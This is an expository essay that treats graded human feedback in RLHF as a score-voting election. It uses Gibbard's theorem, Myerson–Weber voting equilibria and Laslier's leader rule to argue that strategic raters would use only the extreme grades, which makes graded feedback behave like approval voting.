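# Strategic score voting as a model for combining graded human feedback on AI outputs

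## Graded feedback, score voting and strategic ballots

AI developers often ask people to grade a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that would earn high grades. Score voting is an election rule that also uses grades. Every voter grades every candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. Voting theorists have long known that a voter who cares about the result can sometimes do better by giving grades that misstate their opinion. Some people who grade AI answers may also care about the result, and how much of the theory applies to them is an open question.

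### From one grade to a trained model

Most of this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. People called raters ("annotators" or "labelers" in many papers) judge a sample of the model's outputs, where an output is one answer to one prompt. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments so that it can predict how good people would find an output that nobody has judged. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. At this stage researchers call the original model the policy, because they treat it as a set of probabilities over the outputs it might produce.

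Commercial developers publish little about their feedback data, so the easiest example to follow from start to finish is an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a prompt with two answers from different sources and asked them to grade each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three raters graded each answer. If their helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, two more raters graded it. Each answer had an average of 3.41 raters, drawn from a pool of about 1,000 people in the United States.

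Wang and colleagues kept only the three of those grades that agreed most with one another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up on the same prompts and answers, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) averaged the three closest judgments and rounded the result to the nearest whole number, a method they present as consistent with the first dataset.

Suppose three raters give an answer 4, 4 and 1 for helpfulness. Because the grades differ by three points, two more raters grade the answer, and they give it 3 and 2. The closest three of the five grades are 3, 4 and 4, and their mean is 3.67, which rounds to 4 in the dataset. A plain average of all five would have been 2.8, so the combining rule affects the result even when no rater is trying to game it.

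In the early batches, the raters' agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the rule of keeping the closest three grades raised it to 0.706. Wang and colleagues then removed the answers on which raters still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples, and reached 0.791. Some of that rise must reflect raters understanding the task better, and some results simply from removing disagreement. In total, roughly half of all the grades collected were discarded.

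With one recorded grade per output, fitting the reward model is ordinary regression. Wang and colleagues took a large language model, added a final layer that outputs five numbers, one for each attribute, and trained the whole model to minimize the squared difference between predicted and recorded grades. If a developer skips the combining step and feeds in each rater's grade separately, the single prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the grades. The fitting procedure can therefore introduce the mean rule without anyone having chosen it.

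For the last step, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the classical objective: raise the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of an output is proportional to

old probability × exp(β · r),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets how hard the training pushes. Take two answers that the starting model gave equally often, one of them scored a single point higher. At β = 1 the trained policy gives the better one about 2.7 times as often. At β = 5 it is about 150 times as often. A modest difference in grades can become a very large difference in behaviour.

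Newer pipelines still follow this outline. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, had people score generated images from 1 to 5, trained a reward model to predict the scores, and used its predictions to train an image generator. They do not report how many people scored each image or how they combined the scores. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar on a small scale, fitting reward models to human ratings of writing advice. Both teams used versions of a method in which the policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. This makes the method a little like an election, since each output is judged against the others in its group.

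Score voting on AI outputs usually involves very few voters, though. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, observe that existing datasets typically have about three raters per item. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 outputs, on a 1 to 5 scale, and averaged them, but they used the averages to test existing reward models, not to train new ones.

### Grades, pairs and thumbs

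Grades are the less common kind of feedback. In standard RLHF, according to Halpern and colleagues, a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that a rater prefers output y to output z at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A score learned this way therefore has no absolute meaning, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. A grade, however, shows how good an answer is. If a rater gives two answers 0 and 1, a developer knows that both are bad, whereas a pairwise choice records only which one won.

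Pairwise comparisons still have advantages. People often find comparing easier than grading and do it more reliably, and, according to *IRPM* (2026), grades for single answers cost more to collect at scale. Comparisons can also capture distinctions that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters both graded and compared the same answers, Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades.

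Researchers have not settled whether grades or pairwise comparisons train better models. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, Wang and colleagues got 93.0% from a model fitted to helpfulness grades and 92.7% from the best model they trained from scratch on pairs. Their top result, 94.1%, came from combining the two. Xu and colleagues found grades clearly better for images, but they based this on a visual comparison of sample pictures, and their two groups of raters had different instructions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites results favouring pairs for mathematical reasoning and for judging speech quality, and older experiments on Atari games in which neither format was consistently better.

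Many projects mix grades and comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) collected ratings of research hypotheses and converted them into pairs before training. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained mainly on preferences, with grades of single answers as a supplement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses grades of pairs. Three to five raters scored how much better one answer was than the other, from −3 to +3, and the label was the rounded average of the three closest scores.

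The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect the coarsest kind of grade. The user rates one output on a two-point scale, without another output to compare it with.

### Sincere and strategic ballots

The training procedure resembles an election in which outputs are the candidates, raters are the voters, and the mean rule is the method of counting. Conitzer and colleagues, and later Halpern and colleagues, argue in general terms that combining raters' judgments is a problem for social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The specific match with score voting is an inference from the definitions. It is loose in places, since an election fills one seat while a policy keeps giving some probability to many different outputs.

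Score voting is also called range voting or evaluative voting. Approval voting is score voting with only two grades, 0 and 1. Voters approve of as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting for city elections in 2018. In this mapping, a thumbs-up is an approval vote, and a HelpSteer2 rater fills in a score ballot with five possible grades.

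A sincere grade reports what the rater thinks of the output. A strategic grade is one the rater picks for its effect on the result. Conitzer and colleagues give a small example on a scale from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest 3 produces an average of 5. A 0 produces an average of 4, which is nearer to what this rater believes is right, so the rater has a reason to write 0. (The median would stay at 6 whichever of the two the rater wrote.)

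That example concerns the grade of a single output, but a rater has more to consider when several outputs compete. In an invented case, three raters grade outputs A, B and C on a scale from 0 to 4. The first rater's sincere grades are 4 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. The table shows two situations that differ only in how the other two raters graded.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1:** the other two raters' grades, added up | 4 | 6 | 6 | |
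| Total if the first rater is sincere (4, 3, 0) | 8 | 9 | 6 | B |
| Total if the first rater marks B down (4, 0, 0) | 8 | 6 | 6 | A |
| **Situation 2:** the other two raters' grades, added up | 1 | 6 | 8 | |
| Total if the first rater is sincere (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 9 | 8 | B |
| Total if the first rater marks B down (4, 0, 0) | 5 | 6 | 8 | C |

In situation 1, the rater can make their favourite, A, win by marking B down. In situation 2, marking B down makes the output they like least win, even though their opinions are the same. No single ballot is best in both situations. For A to win outright in situation 1, the rater must give B at most a 1. In situation 2, the best result they can get is an outright win for B, which requires giving B at least a 3, so to vote well they need to guess how the others will vote.

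### Gibbard's theorem

In general, no counting rule can make the guessing unnecessary. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under any deterministic rule with three or more possible results, either one participant can dictate the result or a participant's best ballot sometimes depends on what the others do. A rule is strategyproof if it never creates this dependence, so that no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

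Many people know this result in a narrower form, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only elections where voters rank the candidates. Grades carry more information than ranks, but Gibbard's theorem still covers them because it applies whatever the marks on a ballot are supposed to mean. In the theorem, a ballot is any choice from a finite menu, and a rule is any function that takes everyone's choices and returns a result. With three outputs and five grades, the menu has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ballots, and "add up the grades and take the highest total, with ties broken alphabetically" is one such rule.

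Misreporting a ranking requires putting candidates in a false order, but a voter with a graded ballot can keep the true order and exaggerate the distances between candidates. In situation 1 above, for example, grades of 4, 1 and 0 would also have elected A. (In large elections, the best exaggeration usually goes to the ends of the scale.) Strategic grades are therefore hard to spot, because a rater who writes 4, 1, 0 might think that B is poor.

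A couple of exceptions to the theorem look relevant to AI training. With only two possible results, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. This seems to favor pairwise feedback, but only if each choice settles its own pair and nothing else. Once the choices train a reward model that scores every possible output, there are far more than two results, and the guarantee no longer holds. The fact that a policy picks its outputs partly by chance doesn't help much either. In 1978, Gibbard extended his theorem to rules that use chance and showed that the only strategyproof ones are lotteries over rules in which either a single voter's ballot counts or only two results are possible.

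A more promising way to avoid Gibbard's conclusion is to drop the assumption that participants could want anything. If every rater wants only to bring an output's combined grade as close as possible to their own opinion of it, the conclusion no longer follows, and the median becomes strategyproof. Real raters may not have such simple preferences.

Gibbard's theorem also does not establish how often a rater would gain by distorting a grade, or how many raters would do so. The developer must still combine the grades of 4, 4, 1, 3 and 2 into one number. How should the developer do this if raters may distort their grades as voters do?

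## Why a strategic voter uses only the top and bottom grades

For large elections, voting theory predicts that a voter who cares only about who wins will give every candidate either the highest or the lowest grade on the scale. Such a voter uses the grades in between only when there is nothing to gain by moving them. The prediction follows from a model by the game theorists Roger Myerson and Robert Weber. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but the assumptions need more attention.

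### Planning for a close race

Strategic voting is awkward to model in a large election because one ballot almost never changes the result. The usual test in game theory is whether anyone could do better by changing their own action while everyone else's stays the same. Laslier (2006) points out in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* that any result in which one candidate is three votes ahead passes this test, since no single voter could have changed it. The test therefore rules out almost no results.

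In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) assume that voters plan for the rare cases in which their ballot matters. In Florida in 2000, for example, George W. Bush's certified margin over Al Gore was 537 votes, and 97,421 people had voted for Ralph Nader. Laslier recalls that critics often called Nader's voters irrational because they had not considered what their vote would do if Bush and Gore were almost tied. The voters in Myerson and Weber's model consider what their vote would do in a near-tie between each pair of candidates.

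The model groups voters into types and specifies each type's share of the electorate. Voters of the same type have the same utilities, where u(i) measures how much a voter wants candidate i to win. This utility is private, unlike the grade b(i), which the voter writes on the ballot.

Voters care only about the winner, not the size of the winning margin. Conitzer and colleagues' rater, by contrast, wanted a response to average 3. If the other two raters had given it a 6 and a 1, that rater's best grade would have been a 2, which is at neither end of the scale.

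Each voter also assigns every pair of candidates i and j a pivot probability p(i,j), which is the chance, in the voter's view, that the two tie for first place. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, instead uses the probability that i and j are the nearly tied pair, given that some pair is nearly tied. These probabilities add up to 1, and the rescaling doesn't affect how ballots compare because it divides every pivot probability by the same number. Myerson and Weber ignore ties among three or more candidates, which they assume are far rarer than ties between two.

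The assumption that does most of the work concerns influence. If a ballot gives i more points than j, the chance that it takes the victory from j and hands it to i is

p(i,j) × (b(i) − b(j)).

Doubling the difference in grades doubles the influence. To see why this might be reasonable, suppose that B is tied with A or ahead on everyone else's ballots, and that all small leads are about equally likely. A ballot that gives A three more points than B turns a tie into a win for A, overturns leads of one and two points, and turns a lead of three into a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, A gains the equivalent of three wins across these cases. With a nine-point difference, A gains the equivalent of nine.

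In a tight race with thousands of ballots, ten points are small compared with the range over which the totals might vary. Neighbouring leads are therefore about equally likely, which is not the case with three raters.

### The best ballot

A voter's expected gain from a ballot, compared with staying at home, is the influence on each pair multiplied by how much the voter cares about that pair:

sum over all pairs of p(i,j) × (b(i) − b(j)) × (u(i) − u(j)).

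If the voter prefers A to B and grades A higher, the term for that pair is positive. Grading B higher makes it negative.

Each grade appears in several pairs, so it helps to collect the terms by candidate. The term for A and B splits into b(A) × p(A,B) × (u(A) − u(B)) and b(B) × p(A,B) × (u(B) − u(A)). Doing the same for every pair turns the whole sum into

sum over all candidates of b(i) × G(i),

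where G(i) = sum over every other candidate j of p(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j)).

G(i) depends on the voter's utilities and beliefs but not on the voter's grades, so every extra point the voter gives candidate i is worth the same amount, G(i). The voter should therefore give candidate i the top grade if G(i) is positive and the bottom grade if it is negative. If G(i) is zero, the grade makes no difference.

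Weber calls G(i) the voter's "prospective ranking" of a candidate and gives the rule that, under approval voting, the voter should approve of the candidates for whom it is positive. He also notes that G(i) is always positive for the voter's favourite and negative for the candidate they like least. Every term in the favourite's sum compares the favourite with someone worse, so no term can be negative, and likewise no term in the least-liked candidate's sum can be positive. With three candidates, the voter therefore only has to work out whether to approve of the middle one.

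The argument also requires that voters can grade each candidate separately. Under the Borda rule, a voter facing three candidates must give them 2, 1 and 0 points. Weber considers a voter with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 who thinks the first two candidates are the most likely to be close, with pivot probabilities of 0.7 for that pair, 0.2 for the first and third, and 0.1 for the second and third. The values of G are 5.5, −3.0 and −2.5. Because the last two are negative, the voter would rather give no points to the second or third candidate, but one of them must get 1 point. The third gets it because its G is higher, even though the voter likes that candidate least. On a score ballot, the same voter would grade the candidates 10, 0 and 0, and would not have to place the third above the second.

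Myerson and Weber seem to have had other ballots in mind. Their abstract names plurality voting, approval voting and the Borda rule, and Weber's 1995 summary of the paper lists the same three. Neither mentions score voting. But Weber's general definition of a scoring rule covers it, because he allows any collection of sets of points that voters may assign to the candidates. Score voting on a scale from 0 to 10 is the collection of all sets with whole numbers in that range. The conclusion about grades therefore follows easily from their model.

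### The same opinions, two different ballots

Suppose a voter's utilities are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, and the ballot allows grades from 0 to 10. If the voter's sincere grades match those utilities, the honest ballot is 10, 6, 0. The table gives the voter's best ballot under two sets of beliefs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **A and B likeliest to be close:** p(A,B) = 0.6, p(A,C) = 0.3, p(B,C) = 0.1 | | | |
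| G | 5.4 | −1.8 | −3.6 |
| Best grades | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **B and C likeliest to be close:** p(A,B) = 0.1, p(A,C) = 0.3, p(B,C) = 0.6 | | | |
| G | 3.4 | 3.2 | −6.6 |
| Best grades | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The same calculation gives B's grade in both cases. An extra point for B can make B beat A, which loses the voter 4, or make B beat C, which gains the voter 6. In the first case, the expected loss per point is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the expected gain is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so the voter gives B a 0. In the second case, the loss is 0.4 and the gain is 3.6, so the voter gives B a 10. The voter switches from 0 to 10 when p(B,C) passes two thirds of p(A,B), and no middle grade, including the 6, is ever better than both extremes.

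In the first case the best ballot is worth 54 and the sincere one 43.2; in the second, they are worth 66 and 53.2. A sincere voter therefore keeps about four fifths of the possible gain in both cases. In a real election, all these numbers have to be multiplied by the probability that any race is close, so the voter loses only about a fifth of a very small gain. The model predicts the direction in which a strategic voter will move their grades, but it gives no reason to think that many people will vote strategically.

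A voter who exaggerates in the wrong direction does much worse than one who votes honestly. Writing 10, 10, 0 in the first case is worth only 36, and writing 10, 0, 0 in the second is worth 34. Even so, a voter who cannot tell which case they are in should still give B an extreme grade rather than a middle one. If the two cases are equally likely, 10, 10, 0 is worth 51 on average, 10, 6, 0 is worth 48.2, and 10, 0, 0 is worth 44. Being unsure between two sets of beliefs amounts to holding their average, and an extreme ballot is best for that average, as it is for any other set of beliefs.

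A rougher version of the rule, in *range voting harmful* (2024), uses only probabilities. For each candidate, the voter works out how likely the candidate is to be the one they prefer among the top two, and how likely to be the one they like less. The candidate gets a 1 if the first is more likely and a 0 otherwise. This agrees with the table in both cases. But it in effect treats every difference in utility as equally large, so it can go wrong when a voter is nearly indifferent between two candidates and dreads a third.

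### Beliefs that the result bears out

So far we have taken the pivot probabilities as given. In an election with published polls, voters estimate them from the polls, and their responses then change the totals. Myerson and Weber studied where this process could settle.

The ordering condition links voters' beliefs about ties to candidates' expected scores. If candidate i has a higher expected score than candidate j, then for any third candidate l, voters must think a tie for first place between j and l is much less likely than one between i and l. In symbols, p(j,l) ≤ ε × p(i,l), where ε is a small positive number.

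A voting equilibrium is a set of ballots in which each voter's ballot is a best reply to the pivot probabilities, and those probabilities satisfy the ordering condition given the scores that the ballots produce. Both conditions must hold for every ε, however small. Weber compares this to a market, in which prices both reflect what people want to buy and influence it. Myerson and Weber proved that an equilibrium always exists.

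In Weber's main example, a majority could split its vote. Two groups, each with 30% of the voters, like candidates 1 and 2 almost equally and strongly dislike candidate 3. The remaining 40% want only candidate 3. Weber describes the equilibria for approval ballots, so the table below shows each approval as a 10.

| Share of voters | Utilities for 1, 2, 3 | Grades for 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
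| 30% | 9, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| 40% | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| **Average grade** | | **6, 3, 4** |

Candidate 1 wins with an average of 6, and candidate 3 comes second with 4. By the ordering condition, a close race is most likely between 1 and 3, next most likely between 1 and 2, and least likely by far between 2 and 3. Voters in the first group like candidate 2 nearly as much as their favourite, but they still give candidate 2 a 0. For them, G(2) is −1 × p(1,2) + 9 × p(2,3), which is negative because p(2,3) is so small that the first term outweighs the second.

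The mirror image is also an equilibrium. If everyone expects candidate 2 to lead, the two majority groups swap roles and candidate 2 wins, although nobody's opinion of any candidate has changed. These grades reflect voters' expectations as well as their preferences, and the totals do not separate the two.

In Weber's third equilibrium, all three candidates expect about the same score, and voters think a close race between 1 and 2 is nine times as likely as one between either other pair. For the first group, G(2) is then −1 × 9 + 9 × 1 = 0. These voters don't mind whether they approve of their second choice, and in equilibrium a third of each majority group does. On a graded ballot, they could all give their second choice a third of the top grade instead, and the totals would be the same. This is an instance of a general theorem that score voting and approval voting have the same equilibria.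 Strategic voters may therefore use middle grades, but only when the top or bottom grade would serve them equally well.

The pivot probabilities in the earlier table with A, B and C (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) are so similar that they satisfy the ordering condition for every ε only in a three-way contest, where all three candidates have the same expected score. The best-ballot calculation doesn't use the ordering condition, so it works for any beliefs, including mistaken ones.

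### One cut-off or several

A threshold ballot gives the top grade to every candidate above some cut-off and the bottom grade to every candidate below it. A strategic voter's ballot has this form when there are three candidates, because only the middle candidate's grade is in doubt, but it may not when there are four.

Suppose a voter has utilities of 10, 6, 5 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and thinks that only two close races are possible, A against B and C against D, each with probability 0.5. Then G is 2 for A, −2 for B, 2.5 for C and −2.5 for D. The best ballot is 10, 0, 10, 0, which gives C the top grade and B the bottom grade even though the voter prefers B to C. This ballot is worth 45, compared with 25 for the best threshold ballot, 10, 10, 10, 0.

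The voter is behaving sensibly, because points for B can only hurt A and points for C can only hurt D. Weber gives the same construction for any four candidates whom a voter ranks strictly. He notes that the voter's beliefs are odd, since B is more likely to be in a close race with A than with D, and C is more likely to be in one with D than with A. These beliefs could still be reasonable if A and B belonged to one party, C and D belonged to another, and a late scandal was going to sink one of the parties, but nobody knew which. The surviving party's two candidates would then compete for the win, so the only possible close races would be between members of the same party.

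To rule such cases out, Weber assumes that the relative chances of i and j being in a close race with a third candidate are the same whoever the third candidate is. For positive probabilities this is equivalent to giving each candidate a weight w(i), a measure of how strong a contender they are, and setting p(i,j) proportional to w(i) × w(j). Substituting this into the formula for G gives

G(i) proportional to w(i) × (u(i) − m),

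where m is the average of the voter's utilities over all the candidates, weighted by w. The sign now depends only on whether u(i) is above or below m, so there is a single cut-off, and it sits at the weighted average.

The voter with utilities of 10, 6, 5 and 0 shows how the cut-off moves. If the weights are 4, 3, 1 and 1, so that A and B are the strong contenders, the weighted average is 7 and only A gets a 10. If the weights are 1, 1, 3 and 3, the average is 3.875, and A, B and C all get a 10. The cut-off rises when the voter expects a better winner, so fewer candidates get the top grade.

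A voter with no information about the others can treat all close races as equally likely. The weights are then equal, and the cut-off is the plain average, 5.25 in this example, so A and B are above it. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) derives this rule for approval voting without a detailed model of the other voters. It assumes only that the voter's beliefs treat all candidates alike and that the electorate is so large that more than one close race at a time is very unlikely.

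*Range voting optimal strategy theorem* (Smith, 2009) explicitly applies the result to score voting, with the maximum score for approval and the minimum for disapproval. Smith does not know who first noticed the result. Neither source discusses whether it applies to raters. If it did, a rater who knew nothing about the other raters would give a 4 to every output better than the average of the set and a 0 to the rest. With two outputs, as in HelpSteer2, the rater would give the better one a 4 and the other a 0, however close they were in quality.

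### The leader rule

*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) objects to this model because people are notoriously bad at estimating probabilities and rely on rules of thumb instead. It adds that Myerson and Weber's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no way to compute one, so it is unclear how voters would find it. Both objections are fair, but Laslier showed that for approval voting in a large electorate, the fully rational ballot follows a rule of thumb that voters can apply without estimating any probabilities.

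A voter needs to know only which candidates are likely to come first and second. They approve of everyone they prefer to the expected winner and nobody they like less. They also approve of the expected winner if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. Laslier (2009) named this rule in *The Leader Rule*, the published version of the paper.

Laslier derived it from a model in which the only uncertainty comes from counting errors. Each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. In a large electorate these errors nearly cancel out, so the candidates almost always finish in the expected order. Ties for first place are still possible, but they require a very unlikely combination of errors, and some ties are much less likely than others.

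The candidate whom voters expect to come fourth can tie for first place with the third-placed candidate only if the top two lose enough votes to fall below both of them. A tie with the leader is also improbable, but much less so, because the leader only has to fall level, not below. Laslier proved that as the electorate grows, every other candidate becomes overwhelmingly more likely to tie with the leader than with anyone else. The leader is most likely to tie with the runner-up.

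A voter can therefore settle each candidate's grade by looking at one race. The grade of the fourth-placed candidate, for example, matters mainly if that candidate ties with the leader, so the voter compares those two and ignores everyone else. Once the electorate is large enough, ties between that candidate and anyone else are so much rarer that no difference in utility can outweigh the difference in probability. For the same reason, the rule uses only the order of the voter's preferences, so a candidate they like almost as much as the leader gets the same grade as one they detest.

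Suppose that B leads and D is second. The voter with utilities of 10, 6, 5 and 0 approves A because A is better than B, and approves B because B is better than D. If D leads instead, the voter approves A, B and C. The voter can now never approve a candidate while rejecting a better one, because every other candidate is compared with the leader, and the leader's own utility is the cut-off.

Laslier's theorem covers approval ballots, but Myerson and Weber's ordering condition gives the same cut-off for graded ballots if no two candidates have equal expected scores. For any candidate i other than the leader, the condition makes p(i, leader) far larger than i's other pivot probabilities, so G(i) has the same sign as u(i) − u(leader). For the leader, the pivot probability with the runner-up is by far the largest, so G(leader) has the same sign as u(leader) − u(runner-up). The voter therefore gives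 the top grade to every candidate Laslier's voter would approve and the bottom grade to the rest. The main difference is that Myerson and Weber assume the ordering of close races, while Laslier derives it from errors in the count.

When one race dominates like this, the argument for extreme grades no longer requires influence to be exactly proportional to the difference in grades. Proportionality is doubtful when one candidate is well ahead, because a near tie then requires an unusual run of luck, and a gap of nine points may be noticeably more or less likely than a gap of one. But if only the race between i and the leader matters for i's grade, and a bigger difference in grades always gives more influence over that race, the voter should still give i either the top or the bottom grade.

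The rule also determines who wins the election, at least when there are no ties in the expected scores. Every voter approves of exactly one of the top two candidates, so the winner's score is the share of voters who prefer the winner to the runner-up. Every other candidate's score is the share who prefer that candidate to the winner. Laslier used this to prove that the winner must be a Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. If there is no such candidate, no equilibrium without ties exists, because a majority would prefer another candidate to whoever was leading.

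This is consistent with Weber's split majority, where either candidate 1 or candidate 2 could win, because Laslier assumes that no voter is ever indifferent. In Weber's example, the 40% who want candidate 3 are indifferent between the other two. Suppose they even slightly prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, and everyone expects candidate 2 to win. By the leader rule, they now approve of candidate 1 as well as candidate 3, so 70% of voters approve of candidate 1 and 60% approve of candidate 2. Candidate 2 therefore loses despite the expectation, which leaves only the equilibrium in which candidate 1 wins.

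These results depend on the errors being independent, and Laslier says in a note that they would be correlated if the uncertainty were about who turns out to vote. The scandal that sinks one of two parties is an extreme case of correlation. It moves A and B together and C and D together, so C is most likely to tie for first place with D, whoever is ahead in the polls. The best ballot can then again give C the top grade and B the bottom grade, even though the voter prefers B to C.

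## The case for treating graded feedback as approval votes

If strategic voters use only the top and bottom grades, a developer who suspects raters of voting strategically could offer only those two. Raters would mark each output good or bad, and an output's score would be the share of raters who marked it good. Voting theorists have worked out most of the theory behind this proposal, but they did so for elections, so applying their results to AI training is an inference.

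Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, studied a voting method that rescales each person's utilities so that their best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. They showed that only this method satisfies weakened versions of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow had set for collective choice. But people who report their own utilities may distort them. Dhillon and Mertens remarked in passing that, except perhaps in very small groups, voters who want the greatest effect will find that "they should assign either 0 or 1 to every alternative". They thought the method would probably turn into approval voting in practice.

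The remark leaves open whether a graded scale could in principle elect somebody whom approval voting could not, since strategic voters may still use middle grades when they are indifferent, as in Weber's third equilibrium. Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier showed in *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014) that it cannot, at least in large elections.

### Replacing a graded ballot with extreme ones

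Núñez and Laslier sort the ballots on a menu into three types. An abstention ballot gives every candidate the same grade, so it has no effect on who wins. An interior ballot distinguishes between candidates but equals a weighted average of other ballots on the menu. All remaining ballots are extremal. On a scale from 0 to 10, the extremal ballots grade every candidate either 0 or 10 and use each grade at least once.

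The ballot 10, 6, 0 is interior because it is 60% of the ballot 10, 10, 0 plus 40% of the ballot 10, 0, 0. Suppose 100 voters all write 10, 6, 0. Candidate A gets 1,000 points, B gets 600 and C gets none. The totals are the same if 60 of the voters write 10, 10, 0 and the other 40 write 10, 0, 0.

Strategic voters would be willing to make this swap. In Myerson and Weber's model, each point for a candidate has a fixed value to the voter, which means 10, 6, 0 is worth the 60–40 average of the two extreme ballots. If a group casts 10, 6, 0 in a voting equilibrium, that ballot is a best reply, so neither extreme ballot can be worth more. The average can then equal the value of 10, 6, 0 only if all three ballots are worth the same, so the group loses nothing by splitting 60–40. Because the totals stay the same, the old beliefs about close races still fit them, and nobody else has a reason to change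 their ballot. Repeating the swap for every group that uses interior ballots produces an equilibrium with only extremal ones.

Some interior ballots need a different argument. With two candidates, the ballot (6, 4) is a weighted average of 20% (10, 0), 40% (10, 10) and 40% (0, 0). The last two are abstention ballots, which give both candidates the same score and so don't help either one win. A voter who prefers the first candidate could therefore have five times the effect by writing (10, 0). Núñez and Laslier show that no ballot whose average includes an abstention ballot can appear in an equilibrium.

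On a scale from 0 to 10, the extremal ballots, which give every candidate either 0 or 10, are the approval ballots multiplied by ten. Dividing every total by ten doesn't change the order of the candidates, so each equilibrium under score voting has a counterpart under approval voting with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about close races, and vice versa. This holds for any finite number of grades. If raters behaved like the voters in this model, a developer could cut a five-point scale to two points without changing the set of possible winners.

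The same reasoning explains why allowing voters to fill in their ballots in more ways often changes little. Under cumulative voting, for example, voters divide a fixed number of points among the candidates as they like. The extremal ballots give all the points to one candidate, so in large elections the rule is equivalent to plurality voting. Newly permitted ballots can change the equilibria only if at least one of them is extremal. If a designer keeps permitting more ballots without raising the highest grade, the rule ends up equivalent to approval voting.

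Núñez and Laslier say that their results do not hold for small electorates. The proof also preserves only the expected totals. If each of the 100 voters chose between 10, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 0 at random, B's expected total would still be 600 points, but its actual total might be 550 or 650. This variation makes no difference in Myerson and Weber's model, where beliefs about close races depend only on expected scores, but it matters a lot to a developer with few raters.

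### Cautious graders

A second argument for two grades is fairness, which applies even if most raters are honest. Under the mean rule, a rater who grades two outputs 6 and 4 changes the difference between their totals by two points, while a rater who grades them 10 and 0 changes it by ten, five times as much.

Suppose four raters give output A a 6 and output B a 4, and a fifth gives A a 0 and B a 10. A's total is 24 and B's is 26, so B wins even though four of the five raters prefer A. On a two-grade scale, if each rater marks the output they prefer as good and the other as bad, A wins four to one.

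Sometimes the fifth rater deserves the extra influence, for example because they noticed a dangerous error in A. But the same two grades could come from someone who habitually uses the ends of the scale, or from someone who exaggerates to move the averages in B's favor. The developer sees only the grades and can't tell these cases apart. On a graded scale, strategic raters gain influence at the expense of those who honestly report modest opinions.

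Dhillon and Mertens's rescaling would also remove the gap here, since it turns grades of 6 and 4 into 1 and 0, and does the same to grades of 10 and 0. A developer could apply it without giving up the graded scale, but only where each rater has graded several outputs for the same prompt. A rater with three outputs to grade could still exaggerate how good or bad the middle one is, because the rescaling fixes only the highest and lowest grades.

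The two-grade scale is less fair than it first appears. It gives the cautious rater full influence only if their cut-off lies between the two outputs. Somebody who thinks the outputs deserve a 6 and a 4 might mark both good or both bad, and would then have no influence on which wins. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, it falls between 4 and 6 one time in five. On average, the cautious rater still has a fifth of the influence of the rater whose opinions are 10 and 0. The gain in fairness comes from raters who look at the competing outputs and place their cut-off between them, as a strategic voter following the leader rule would. A developer could require every rater to mark at least one output good and one bad, but with two outputs that is a pairwise comparison.

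### Who wins approval elections

If strategic grading amounts to approval voting, the quality of the result depends on which candidates win in equilibrium. Game theorists have studied this mostly with Poisson games, in which the number of voters is random. This randomness lets them calculate the chance of each close race from how people vote, whereas Myerson and Weber had assumed that some races were more likely than others.

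Early results favoured approval voting. Myerson (2002), in *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games*, found that in simple contests between two camps, approval equilibria are always majoritarian and efficient, which is not true of other scoring rules. In another of Myerson's examples, every voter ranks the same candidate first. Approval voting always elects that candidate, but plurality voting may not, because voters may all believe the candidate has no chance. Núñez, in *A study of Approval voting on Large Poisson Games*, found that the equilibrium winner is the Condorcet winner when candidates lie along a line and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite.

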